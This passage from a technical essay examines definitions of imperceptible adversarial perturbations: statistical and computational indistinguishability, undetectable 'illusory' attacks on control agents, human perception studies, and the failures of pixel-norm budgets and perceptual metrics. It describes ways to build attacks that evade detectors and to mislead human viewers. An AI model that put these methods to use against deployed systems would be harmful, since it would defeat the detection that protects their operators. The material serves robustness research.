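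None of these experiments test whether a machine could tell the images apart, or whether a person could with better eyesight, a better screen or more practice than the participants. *SCOOTER* instead averages people's ratings of how real an image looks, which doesn't require comparing it with the original.

### The best possible detector

The statistical definition replaces the viewer with an ideal detector. A fair coin toss determines whether a picture is drawn from a source of unaltered pictures, with distribution $P$, or a source of altered ones, with distribution $Q$. The detector must then classify the picture by source, using exact descriptions of both distributions and unlimited computing power.

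Any such detector amounts to a set $A$ of pictures that it flags as altered. It is right if the picture is altered and in $A$, or unaltered and outside $A$, which happens with probability

$$\tfrac12 Q(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-P(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big)$$

The best detector chooses the set that makes $Q(A)-P(A)$ as large as possible. This largest value is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

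$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

If the distance is 0.1, the best possible detector, even with unlimited computing power, is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55.

That limit applies to one picture. Suppose the only clue is a pattern that appears in 55% of altered pictures and 45% of unaltered ones, so the distance is 0.1. A detector that receives 100 independent pictures from the same source and decides by majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,000 pictures it is almost never wrong. An attacker who sends one picture can therefore tolerate a larger distance than one who sends thousands.

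This definition of statistical indistinguishability doesn't refer to the original picture, so it is useful only for a detector that has to judge pictures without their originals. A detector that had the original could compare the two files number by number and spot any change, even one grey level in one pixel. Computing the distance also requires the exact distributions, which nobody knows for photographs.

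### Attacks that leave the statistics alone

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies a statistical definition to programs that control simulated machines through a series of decisions, such as how to move a cart to keep a pole balanced. At every step the program reads the machine's state and chooses an action, and the attacker can falsify the readings. A false reading may look normal by itself but still reveal the attack, because a real pole doesn't jump from one angle to another. The paper therefore limits how much the attack may alter the distribution of whole sequences of readings and actions.

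They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of total variation. Let $\rho(\tau)$ be the probability of a sequence $\tau$ without the attack and $\rho_\nu(\tau)$ its probability under attack $\nu$. The attacker tries to lower the program's reward as far as possible while keeping

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho}\left[\log\frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

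In this formula $\varepsilon$ limits detectability, not pixel distance. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ when the divergence is computed with natural logarithms. If the divergence is 0.02, the best detector is therefore at most 55% accurate, provided it sees only one sequence.

A one-step example shows the trade-off between damage and detectability. The simulated world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. An attacker who always reports the wrong state does the most damage, but the program then receives state 1 two-thirds of the time. The total variation distance between the distributions of readings with and without the attack is 1/3, so a detector can be right with probability 2/3 after a single reading. The attacker can instead lie every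 time the true state is 1 and half the time when it is 2. The program then receives state 1 exactly a third of the time, as it would without an attack, so nobody can detect the attack from the readings. This attack does less damage. The program's average reward, which depends on the true state as well as the action, is 1 without an attack, 0 under the first attack and 1/6 under the undetectable one.

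Franzmeyer and colleagues used symmetry to build an undetectable attack for the cart and three other simulated machines. The attacker first reports a mirror image of the true state, then simulates how that imaginary machine would respond to the program's actions. A pole leaning left appears to lean right, and it moves as a real pole would. An automatic detector set to raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal runs also flagged about 3% of the runs under this attack. On the cart, the program's average score fell from 500 to 30.1.

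They also trained attacks that allow a small divergence. The detector flagged these in at most 3.7% of runs, compared with at least 95.6% for an established attack with the same budget of 0.2 per step. These rates are weaker evidence of indistinguishability than they seem, because the definition concerns the best possible detector and the result shows only that one good detector failed. The training also replaces the divergence with a simpler penalty, the squared gap between the reported reading and the one that the machine's physics predicts.

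Ten graduate students watched an introductory video of each machine running normally, then marked short clips that seemed to show a different machine. They marked 34.2% of the normal clips, 32.4% of those with the trained attack and 81.4% of those with the established attack. The established attack was clearly easier to detect than the trained one, but a study with ten people and so many false alarms could easily have missed a modest difference between the normal clips and those with the trained attack.

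### Detectors with limited computing power

The ideal detector may need longer than the age of the universe to decide. Cryptographers therefore count only efficient detectors, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a size parameter $k$, such as the length of a secret key. Two families of sources, $X_k$ and $Y_k$, are *computationally indistinguishable* if for every efficient detector $D$

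$$\big|\Pr[D(X_k)=1]-\Pr[D(Y_k)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(k)$$

where 1 means that the detector flags the picture. The right-hand side is *negligible*, meaning that as $k$ grows it eventually falls below $1/k$, $1/k^2$, $1/k^3$ and every other inverse power of $k$.

To see how this differs from the statistical definition, suppose the last bit of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10-sized image is truly random. An attacker overwrites those bits with the output of a cryptographic generator seeded with a secret 128-bit key. The generator can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{3072}$ possible patterns, so the total variation distance between the original and altered distributions is almost exactly 1. A detector with unlimited computing power could try every key and would almost always be right. No known program can do this in a feasible time, so in practice the altered images pass as unaltered.

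This definition is hard to apply to real photographs because "negligible" describes what happens as $k$ grows, and a benchmark has images of one fixed size. A tester can substitute a concrete limit, such as "no program that runs for less than a day is right more than 51% of the time". But no one knows how to prove that about photographs, so testers can only try the detectors they have.

Whether the attacker or the defender moves first also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces images from a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train a detector on them. But an attacker who knows the detector can redesign the attack to evade it, which is how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many published detection methods. A detector's success against an existing attack is therefore little evidence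 that an efficient detector exists for the next one.

### Passing one test and failing another

It is easy to make a change that people miss but a simple program detects. For example, rounding every colour value in a photograph down to an even number moves each value by at most one level out of 255, which nobody would notice. But ordinary photographs contain many odd values, so a program that checks for them can identify the altered files almost without error, even without the originals.

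Conversely, a perturbation can be statistically undetectable even when it is obvious to anyone who has the originals. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show goldfinches and half show pineapples, and an attacker replaces each goldfinch picture with a randomly chosen pineapple picture and vice versa. The pictures, viewed one at a time, have the same distribution as before, so no detector can do better than chance, even though every label is now wrong.

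The claim that indistinguishable changes preserve content is therefore false under these forms of the statistical and computational definitions. They constrain the overall mix of pictures, which can stay the same even when the meaning of every picture changes. The mirrored pole is a real example, in which the readings are false but statistically perfect. The claim could hold only under a definition that compares each altered picture with its own original.

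### Must an undetectable change preserve content?

If people can't distinguish two pictures at all, even when they use everything they see, the same share of people must call each of them a 3, because a difference in those shares could be used to detect the change. Suppose 90% of people call the original a 3 and only 60% call the altered version a 3. If the two versions are shown equally often, someone who guesses that a picture is altered whenever a viewer doesn't say "3" would be right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 by chance.

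If people can distinguish the two pictures slightly, the share who give a particular label can change slightly. The change is at most the total variation distance between people's internal readings of the two pictures, which is in the table's last column. At d′ = 1, a viewer shown one of the pictures can tell which it is at most 69% of the time. This corresponds to a distance of 0.38, so the share could change by up to 38 percentage points. If 95% of people call the original picture a 3, at least 57% would still call the changed one a 3, but a share that starts at 60% could drop to 22%. At d′ = 0.1, the limit is only four percentage points.

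The argument holds only if the people looking for the change are as capable as the people providing the labels. A radiologist may base a diagnosis on a faint shadow in a chest X-ray that students recruited online can't see. The experiment must also measure everything viewers could detect, but people may miss changes they would have noticed if they had known what to look for.

Pictures near the border between two classes cause a more basic problem. A chain of tiny steps can lead from a handwritten 3 to a 5. Suppose each step shifts the viewer's reading by d′ = 0.1 in the same direction. Nobody would notice any one step, but after 30 steps the total is d′ = 3, and a viewer comparing the last picture with the first is right 98% of the time. Indistinguishability in the everyday sense is therefore not transitive, because A can look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different.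 Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the example of a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time and never seems to stop being a heap at any particular grain.

If every picture has one definite label, the label must change at some step of the chain, even though nobody can notice that step. So a tester has to give up either definite labels or the claim that unnoticeable changes always preserve content.

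Instead of giving each picture a definite label, the tester can record the share of people who choose each label. The share answering "3" then falls gradually along the chain, and no single step has to change the content. This seems to describe what people see more accurately. But a benchmark usually scores a model against one label per picture, and converting shares into labels requires a cutoff, which creates a border again. If a label requires 70% agreement, an unnoticeable step from 71% to 69% removes it. In a benchmark with definite labels, then, the claim that unnoticeable changes preserve content has to fail near the borders.

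A stricter definition also avoids the problem. If "indistinguishable" means that discrimination stays exactly at chance over unlimited trials, the relation is transitive, because two pictures that each produce the same readings as a third also produce the same readings as each other. At least one step from 3 to 5 must then be distinguishable, if only very slightly. The claim therefore holds in theory, though no experiment could find that step.

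### Do small changes sway people?

A change that is strictly indistinguishable can't influence people's answers, since any consistent influence would make it detectable. But people might still respond to a change they don't consciously notice. Two often-cited experiments come close to testing this, though neither quite settles it.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of high-contrast noise. In each session, viewers chose between two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). The researchers computed changes of 32 levels out of 255 that pushed ten neural networks towards the wrong class of the pair. As a control, they added the same changes upside down, which keeps the size of the changes the same but destroys their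 match with the picture.

On the cat and dog pictures, 29 of 35 people were less accurate with the attacked images than with clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than with the upside-down control. The other two pairs gave similar results. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, a viewer might have to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". People chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three groups, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

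Elsayed and colleagues chose 32 levels so that people could notice the change but, with unlimited time, would still give the picture its original label. The experiment therefore tests how visible, content-preserving changes affect hurried viewers.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) repeated their first experiment with 50 new participants and no time limit on viewing. People still made more errors on attacked images of cats and dogs than on the controls (13.5% against 8.9%). They accept that some of the original effect may come from the noise covering important parts of the picture.

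The main experiments used smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Each of three experiments had just under 400 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In the third experiment, one version was altered towards the class in question and the other towards a different class. The photograph might show an omelette, so neither answer was obviously right. Averaged over the four sizes of change, participants chose the version altered towards the class in question five to seven percentage points more often than chance.

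Even a change of two levels had a measurable effect. People agreed with the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, while a neural network not used to create the changes agreed on 85.3%. Treated as a forced choice, 52% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07, far below any usual threshold for noticing, and measuring it took hundreds of people. The changes slightly influenced comparisons between two pictures but mostly preserved their content, since participants made relatively few errors when naming what single pictures showed, even at 16 levels.

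It is less clear whether people noticed the changes. Participants could see both versions at once, and in a control experiment the attacked images looked more distorted than versions with the same change flipped left to right. Veerabadran and colleagues report further evidence that people weren't choosing based on distortion. That evidence supports an effect specific to the attack's target class, but it doesn't show that people failed to notice the changes.

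Researchers also dispute how far people and networks agree on adversarial images in general. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement was weak, varied widely between people and images, and dropped to near chance after controlling for details such as the choice of images and answer options. The paper attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. It predates the experiments with small changes and doesn't refute them, but it is a good reason to read the 52% result as a small bias in one carefully arranged task.

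## How well do pixel norms stand in for the two notions?

In a 32 × 32 colour image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the pattern one pixel to the right swaps the black and white columns. All 3,072 values change by 1, the full brightness range. The L-infinity distance is 1, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$, about 111 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. No two images of this size can be further apart in either norm. But the new picture shows the same stripes, and a viewer would have to check whether the left edge is black or white to tell the two apart.

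Photographs have fewer sharp edges than stripes, so moving them changes the pixels less, but the distances are still very large. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two small photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. A network classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck, though a person can easily recognize both animals. Each altered picture differed from its original by a Euclidean distance of at least 15.83 and an L-infinity distance of at least 0.87. These distances exceed the usual budgets for robustness tests, so such tests would have excluded both pictures.

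Sharif and colleagues argue that a pixel-norm distance within a set limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look similar.

### Equally distant pictures can look very different

Engineers who compress and transmit images had a similar complaint before most research on adversarial examples began. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) criticised the measure of that name, which had dominated their field for more than 50 years. It is the average of the squared pixel differences, so two altered versions of a picture with the same error are at the same Euclidean distance from the original.

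In one study, a photograph of Einstein with 256 brightness levels was altered in six ways, each with a mean squared error between 306 and 313, or a typical change of about 17.6 levels per pixel. The version with a uniform brightness shift still looks good, while the blurred and heavily compressed versions look badly damaged. Slightly shifting, rotating or shrinking the photograph produced errors between 577 and 873 with almost no visible loss of quality. An error budget that excludes these versions can therefore still allow the blurred one.

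Wang and Bovik attribute the trouble to the fact that a pixel norm doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling both pictures in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged. It also doesn't depend on whether each change makes a pixel lighter or darker. Adding 20 levels to every pixel makes a picture a little brighter, whereas adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting 20 from others at random covers it in grain. The two changes have the same size in every pixel norm, provided no value goes out of range.

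Pixel norms also treat every part of a picture as equally important. In another of their examples, noise of uniform strength is severe on a face and hardly visible in areas with a lot of texture. Noise within the same budget may therefore be invisible in a photograph of gravel but visible in a clear sky, so a fixed budget is a poor test of indistinguishability even when the only change is noise.

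### Turning one digit into another within the budget

Unsoundness is harder to demonstrate, because a tester has to find a picture that is close to the original but that people label differently. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online for three studies, each testing a different pixel norm. The third norm, L0, counts how many pixels differ. Separate groups saw the originals and the altered versions, so seeing one could not influence how people labeled the other. When the researchers changed about 4% of an MNIST digit's pixels (roughly 31 of 784) in a way designed to mislead both people and a network, people gave the correct label only 3% of the time. Earlier attacks had changed a similar number of pixels.

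The pictures in those earlier attacks may still have had correct labels. An ordinary attack searches for changes that mislead a model, and it may never find the ones that mislead people, as Sharif and colleagues point out. They show that the budget permits images that mislead people, but not how often a standard attack produces them.

Tramèr and colleagues studied what models do with such pictures. They use the term *invariance adversarial example* for a picture $x^*$ within the budget that people assign to a different class, while the model's answer stays the same:

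$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\bot,\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

The third condition excludes pictures that are merely unreadable. The usual adversarial example is the reverse case, in which the model's answer changes but the true label does not.

To make candidates automatically, the researchers took a digit from the MNIST test set and looked for a training digit of a different class that resembled it. They could rotate the training digit by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to six pixels, slant it and resize it, since these changes rarely alter which digit it is. They then moved each pixel of the original as far towards the matching digit as the L-infinity budget allowed. For a second set, one of the researchers altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

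Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits. The table shows the share of altered digits for which at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| L-infinity budget | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The higher figure in each row is more relevant. Robust accuracy covers every image within the budget, so a single label-changing image makes the rule unsound for that digit. A failed attempt to change a label proves little, because a more skilled editor might have succeeded. These percentages are therefore minimum estimates of how often the budget is unsound.

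In another automated attack, which limited the number of changed pixels, people agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 digits. The successful attacks changed 26 pixels on average. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

### A correct proof about wrong labels

One of the models they tested, by Zhang and colleagues, provably keeps the original label on at least 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change within an L-infinity budget of 0.4. On the 100 pictures altered automatically at that budget, the model kept the original label for 96 but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 pictures altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

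People gave a new label to 37% of the automatically altered pictures and 88% of those altered by hand, so a model that never changed its answer would score 63% and 12%. The model's scores are close to these. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model will keep the original label, which is the wrong answer when people change the label.

A model can be stable at a budget of 0.4 without recognising digits as people do. Suppose the original is a 1 drawn in pure white on black. Within that budget, an attacker can add the top bar of a 7 at 40% brightness and dim the original stroke to 60%. Most people would probably read the result as a grey 7. But a program that first turns every pixel brighter than 50% white and every other pixel black would recover the original 1 exactly, whatever the attacker did within the budget. Zhang's model doesn't necessarily work this way.

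Models trained to resist attacks did worse on these pictures than ordinary models did. The standard method, adversarial training, trains a model on attacked images with their original labels. On the automatically generated pictures that had changed label at the 0.3 budget, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. That set had only 21 pictures, so the exact figures mean little. But the ordinary model also did best on the other two sets of automatically generated pictures, and agreement with people fell as the researchers trained with larger budgets.

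The side effect also extended beyond the training budget. A model trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, so its resistance to ordinary attacks barely carried over, but it still did worse than an undefended network on the label-changing pictures at 0.3 and above.

### Why can't a better budget fix both faults?

Fixing unsoundness requires a smaller budget, while fixing incompleteness requires a larger one. The smallest label-changing distance, $\varepsilon^*(x)$, shows why no budget in between fixes both.

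Let $x_2$ be the closest image to $x$ that belongs to a different class, so its distance from $x$ is exactly $\varepsilon^*(x)$. Suppose another image, $x_1$, has the same label as $x$ but is further away:

$$\mathcal{O}(x_1)=\mathcal{O}(x),\qquad \|x_1-x\|>\varepsilon^*(x)=\|x_2-x\|$$

No budget makes the rule both sound and complete. If the budget is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the rule allows $x_2$ and is unsound. If it is smaller, the rule excludes $x_1$ and is incomplete. A model with perfect robust accuracy must therefore give $x_2$ the wrong label under the larger budget, and may still fail on $x_1$ under the smaller one.

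The argument would fail only if no image had such an $x_1$. The distance would then essentially have to be aligned with people's labels, and by Lemma 4 an aligned distance already solves the classification task. Switching from one pixel norm to another therefore changes the faults but doesn't remove them. The black-and-white 1 is an extreme case for L-infinity, because moving it sideways by one pixel is a change of 1, and a budget of 1 allows every possible image.

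Gilmer and colleagues showed the same conflict by attacking the best MNIST defence of the time, which was trained for an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Their attack left pixels in or near the digit's strokes unchanged and could alter the background by any amount. The digits were still easy to read, but the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. They point out that a norm ball large enough to contain these images would also contain images of other digits.

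A benchmark normally applies one budget to all its images. To avoid changing any label, that budget has to be below the smallest $\varepsilon^*(x)$ in the test set, which belongs to the image that is easiest to relabel. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* links the existence of label-changing attacks to an image's contrast. This is plausible because redrawing a faint grey digit on a grey background takes a smaller change than redrawing a white one on black.

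### Larger budgets on colour photographs

MNIST digits are unusual pictures, and budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times those for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to withstand such large changes. They expect the same conflict on photographs once stronger models exist, and cite some early signs. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain. On CIFAR-10, Sharif's group reliably misled people with changes of 25/255.

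*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, distinguishes attacks that preserve an image's label from attacks that change it, and applies this distinction to CIFAR-10. It treats a perturbation bound of 8/255 as small enough for every image to keep its label. At 32/255, many attacked images change label, and the paper considers robustness there practically irrelevant. The difficult case is 16/255, where some attacked images look unchanged and others look partly like another class.

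In the paper's example, a frog begins to look like a deer at 16/255. Ordinary adversarial training still teaches the model to classify the image as a frog, which conflicts with what it learns from real pictures of deer. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 16 percentage points with each of four existing training methods. With two of the methods, it even lowered accuracy under attacks at 16/255, the budget the models had trained for.

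We would expect these results if wrong labels were harming the training. But training against stronger attacks is also harder in general, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

Addepalli and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by treating the two kinds of image differently. They couldn't ask people to label images during training, so they relied on how each attack works. At a large budget, attacks that follow a robust model's gradients (the directions in which small pixel changes most affect its answer) tend to produce images that resemble another class. Attacks that use no gradients mostly leave the label unchanged, but they need 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image, so for training the researchers used a faster substitute based on a learned measure of similarity.

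The method trains the model to keep its prediction the same on images that should keep their label. On the others, it lets the prediction move part of the way towards the model's prediction on a more heavily attacked version. Its reported results are better than those of earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. Its weakness is that it uses the model's own prediction in place of the oracle's, so it depends on the model already classifying images much as people do.

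### Keeping the label while the picture dissolves

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) replaces the usual maximum distance from the original picture with a minimum. The attack has to move the picture at least that far without changing the model's original, correct answer. At each step, it adjusts the pixels to make the model more confident in that answer, then moves the picture further from the original if it is still too close.

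On CIFAR-10, the attacked model gave every altered picture its original label, even at a Euclidean distance of about 16, where the pictures looked like coloured noise. People labelled 85% of the unaltered pictures correctly, 63% at a distance of 5, and only 8% at 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Only five people took part, and the 8% comes from 12 judgements, so that figure is very uncertain. Borji's larger experiments used other networks in place of people, and one network still labelled 48.5% of the pictures correctly at a distance of 16.

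The slightly shifted and rotated photographs that Sharif's group measured were about as far from their originals, in Euclidean distance, as other CIFAR-10-sized pictures that are almost impossible to label. A picture at that distance can therefore still plainly show a dog.

Most of these pictures aren't invariance adversarial examples in Tramèr's sense, because people don't see a different class in them. Whether the model makes an error when no answer is correct is also debatable, though its near-total confidence is clearly a fault. Adversarial training didn't help, as a model with 45% robust accuracy under ordinary attacks also kept its answer on all the dissolved pictures. A good score inside the norm ball therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will detect when a picture's content is gone.

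### What pixel norms are good for

Despite these faults, researchers have good reasons to use pixel norms. The main one is that they support label propagation (giving a perturbed image the label of the original), which is reasonable when the perturbation budget is small enough and the original images are clear.

Pixel norms are also quick to compute and mathematically convenient. Wang and Bovik note that the squared error takes one multiplication and two additions per pixel and has no settings to adjust. It changes smoothly as the pixels change, which helps programs search for the best or worst image. Norms also obey the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two images is never longer than the distance by way of a third. Proofs of robustness depend on simple properties like this, and nobody can offer a comparable proof for "every change that a person would accept".

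Goodfellow and his co-authors preferred the L-infinity norm partly because digital devices round brightness values and so lose very small changes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", because the number of pixels changed also affects what people notice.

Goodfellow later gave a stronger reason, based on real MNIST digits. He found a 7 and a 9 at a Euclidean distance of only 3.21. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.3 at every pixel of the 7 moves it a distance of $0.3\times 28=8.4$, so the noisy 7 is further from the original than the 9 is. In the L-infinity norm, the noisy 7 is closer, as it should be, at a distance of 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the 9. He adds that other norms can do better in other examples.

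According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the norm ball as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. A toy problem doesn't have to be complete, so the stripe example doesn't count against it. But Gilmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the best solutions essentially trained models on the test's own measure and didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. Researchers still study pixel-norm attacks, as in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026).

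### Real images of different classes lie far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that the usual budgets are safe. It reports the smallest L-infinity distance between training images with different labels in each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Typical budget | Closest pair with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
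| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. In all four datasets, the closest pair is at least three times as far apart as the typical budget.

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever classes are this well separated. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and an attacker moves an image $x$ by less than $r$ to $x'$. By the triangle inequality, any image $z$ from another class satisfies

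$$\|x'-z\|\ \ge\ \|x-z\|-\|x'-x\|\ >\ 2r-r=r$$

So $x'$ is within $r$ of its original class and more than $r$ from all the others, so a classifier that picks the nearest class always gives it the original label. They conclude that robust models don't have to be less accurate on ordinary images, contrary to what several earlier papers suggested.

Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn one from the training data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of artificial tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. One learning method reaches perfect ordinary accuracy on all of them, but no method can average 51% robust accuracy from the training data.

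Neither result involves the oracle. Yang's group measured distances between images that somebody had put in a dataset, whereas $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is a minimum over all possible images. The dataset contains only a few of the images with other labels, and the closest of those few can't be closer than the closest of all:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)\ \le\ \min\{\|x-z\| : z\text{ in the dataset},\ \mathcal{O}(z)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

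The measured separation is therefore an upper limit on the smallest label-changing distance. A safe budget would need a lower limit.

In Tramèr's experiment, people agreed on a new label for 26% of the MNIST digits altered by hand within a radius of 0.3. The closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so balls of that radius around them don't touch. The relabelled pictures aren't in MNIST, which contains centred, tidied scans of handwriting, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of the dataset might not include them. If the test digits are as well separated as the training digits, the classifier in Yang's proof would have perfect robust accuracy at 0.3, but it would give every relabelled picture its original label and so be wrong about all of them.

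Models can learn this fault because unusual pictures are missing from the test data as well as the training data. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 barely affect that number, but it is presumably a poor clue for 8s in general. A model that relies on such clues can have high ordinary and robust accuracy, and the problem shows up only on pictures from outside the dataset.

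Yang and colleagues say that their measurements describe the data, not the whole distribution it came from. The later paper *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) is less careful. It takes the finding to mean that real-world objects of different classes are always a minimum distance apart, and uses this to argue that a system is safe.

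The separation between classes does rule out some budgets. If two images belong to different classes, their pixel-by-pixel average can't have the correct label for both. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.212 apart, so the average is 0.106, or about 27/255, from each. A budget of that size must be unsound for at least one of the two images. The usual 8/255 is well below this limit, but finding out whether it is sound requires searching within it for label-changing images and showing them to people.

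## Can a learned measure of visual similarity do better?

Pixel norms fail partly because they ignore how a change relates to the rest of the picture. In 2004, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed measuring how much of a picture's structure survives, on the assumption that human vision has adapted to pick out structure. Their measure, *structural similarity* or SSIM, slides a small window over both pictures and compares the brightness values $x$ and $y$ inside it:

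$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ shows whether the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

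In a patch with an average brightness of 0.5, adding 0.1 to every pixel affects only the first factor and gives a score of 0.98. Randomly adding 0.1 to some pixels and subtracting it from others raises the variance instead, which gives a score of about 0.68 in a smooth patch (standard deviation 0.1) and 0.95 in a textured one (standard deviation 0.3). Pixel norms give all these changes the same size.

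But SSIM still compares the pictures position by position. Moving the black and white stripes by one pixel turns every light column dark, so two pictures that look alike score close to −1, the worst possible score.

### Comparing network features

A network that classifies photographs processes them in layers. At each position in a grid, a layer produces a list of numbers called features, which describe things like edges, textures and shapes. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, used the distance between two pictures' features as a measure of how different they look. They called it *learned perceptual image patch similarity*, or LPIPS:

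$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\|_2^2$$

The program runs both pictures through the same network. At each position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, it scales each picture's list of features to length 1, subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each difference by a weight from $w_l$, squares the results, and adds them up. It then averages these sums over the layer's $H_l\times W_l$ positions and adds the averages from all the layers.

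To fit the weights, Zhang's group distorted each small image patch in two ways and asked people online which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing networks. The group collected 484,000 of these judgements in a dataset called BAPPS. They then trained a small extra network to predict people's choices from the two LPIPS distances. This training adjusted the weights but left the main network unchanged.

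Guessing would agree with people's choices 50% of the time. Euclidean distance agreed 63.2% of the time, SSIM 63.1%, and three classification networks between 67.0% and 68.9% before any fitting. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. A measure that always picked the majority's choice would do better than that, although the paper treats 73.9% as a ceiling. For example, if four out of five people prefer one version, such a measure agrees with people's choices 80% of the time, while a person agrees with other people's choices 68% of the time on average.

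LPIPS is therefore clearly better than a pixel norm at this task, but the task concerns appearance, not content. Zhang and colleagues used patches of only 64 × 64 pixels so that people would pay less attention to what the picture showed. They also point out that similarity depends on context. For example, a red circle is more like a red square if colour matters, but more like a blue circle if shape matters.

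Newer measures come somewhat closer to measuring content. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) describes DreamSim, an ensemble of three large networks fitted to human choices from the NIGHTS dataset. The images in NIGHTS are larger and differ in pose, perspective, colour, shape and number of objects. DreamSim still doesn't receive the list of labels, so its score can't reflect whether turning a goldfinch blue matters for the task.

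### Replacing the pixel budget with an LPIPS budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built a perturbation rule from LPIPS. They start from an ideal distance $d^*$, which says how different two pictures look to people, and a threshold below which nobody can tell them apart. Nobody can compute $d^*$, so they substitute an LPIPS distance without the fitted weights:

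$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The function $\phi$ lists all the picture's scaled features. The distance between two such lists is the square root of Zhang's formula without the weights. The rule is meant to capture indistinguishability, so Laidlaw's group explicitly leaves out visible changes that keep the label, such as a sticker added to the scene.

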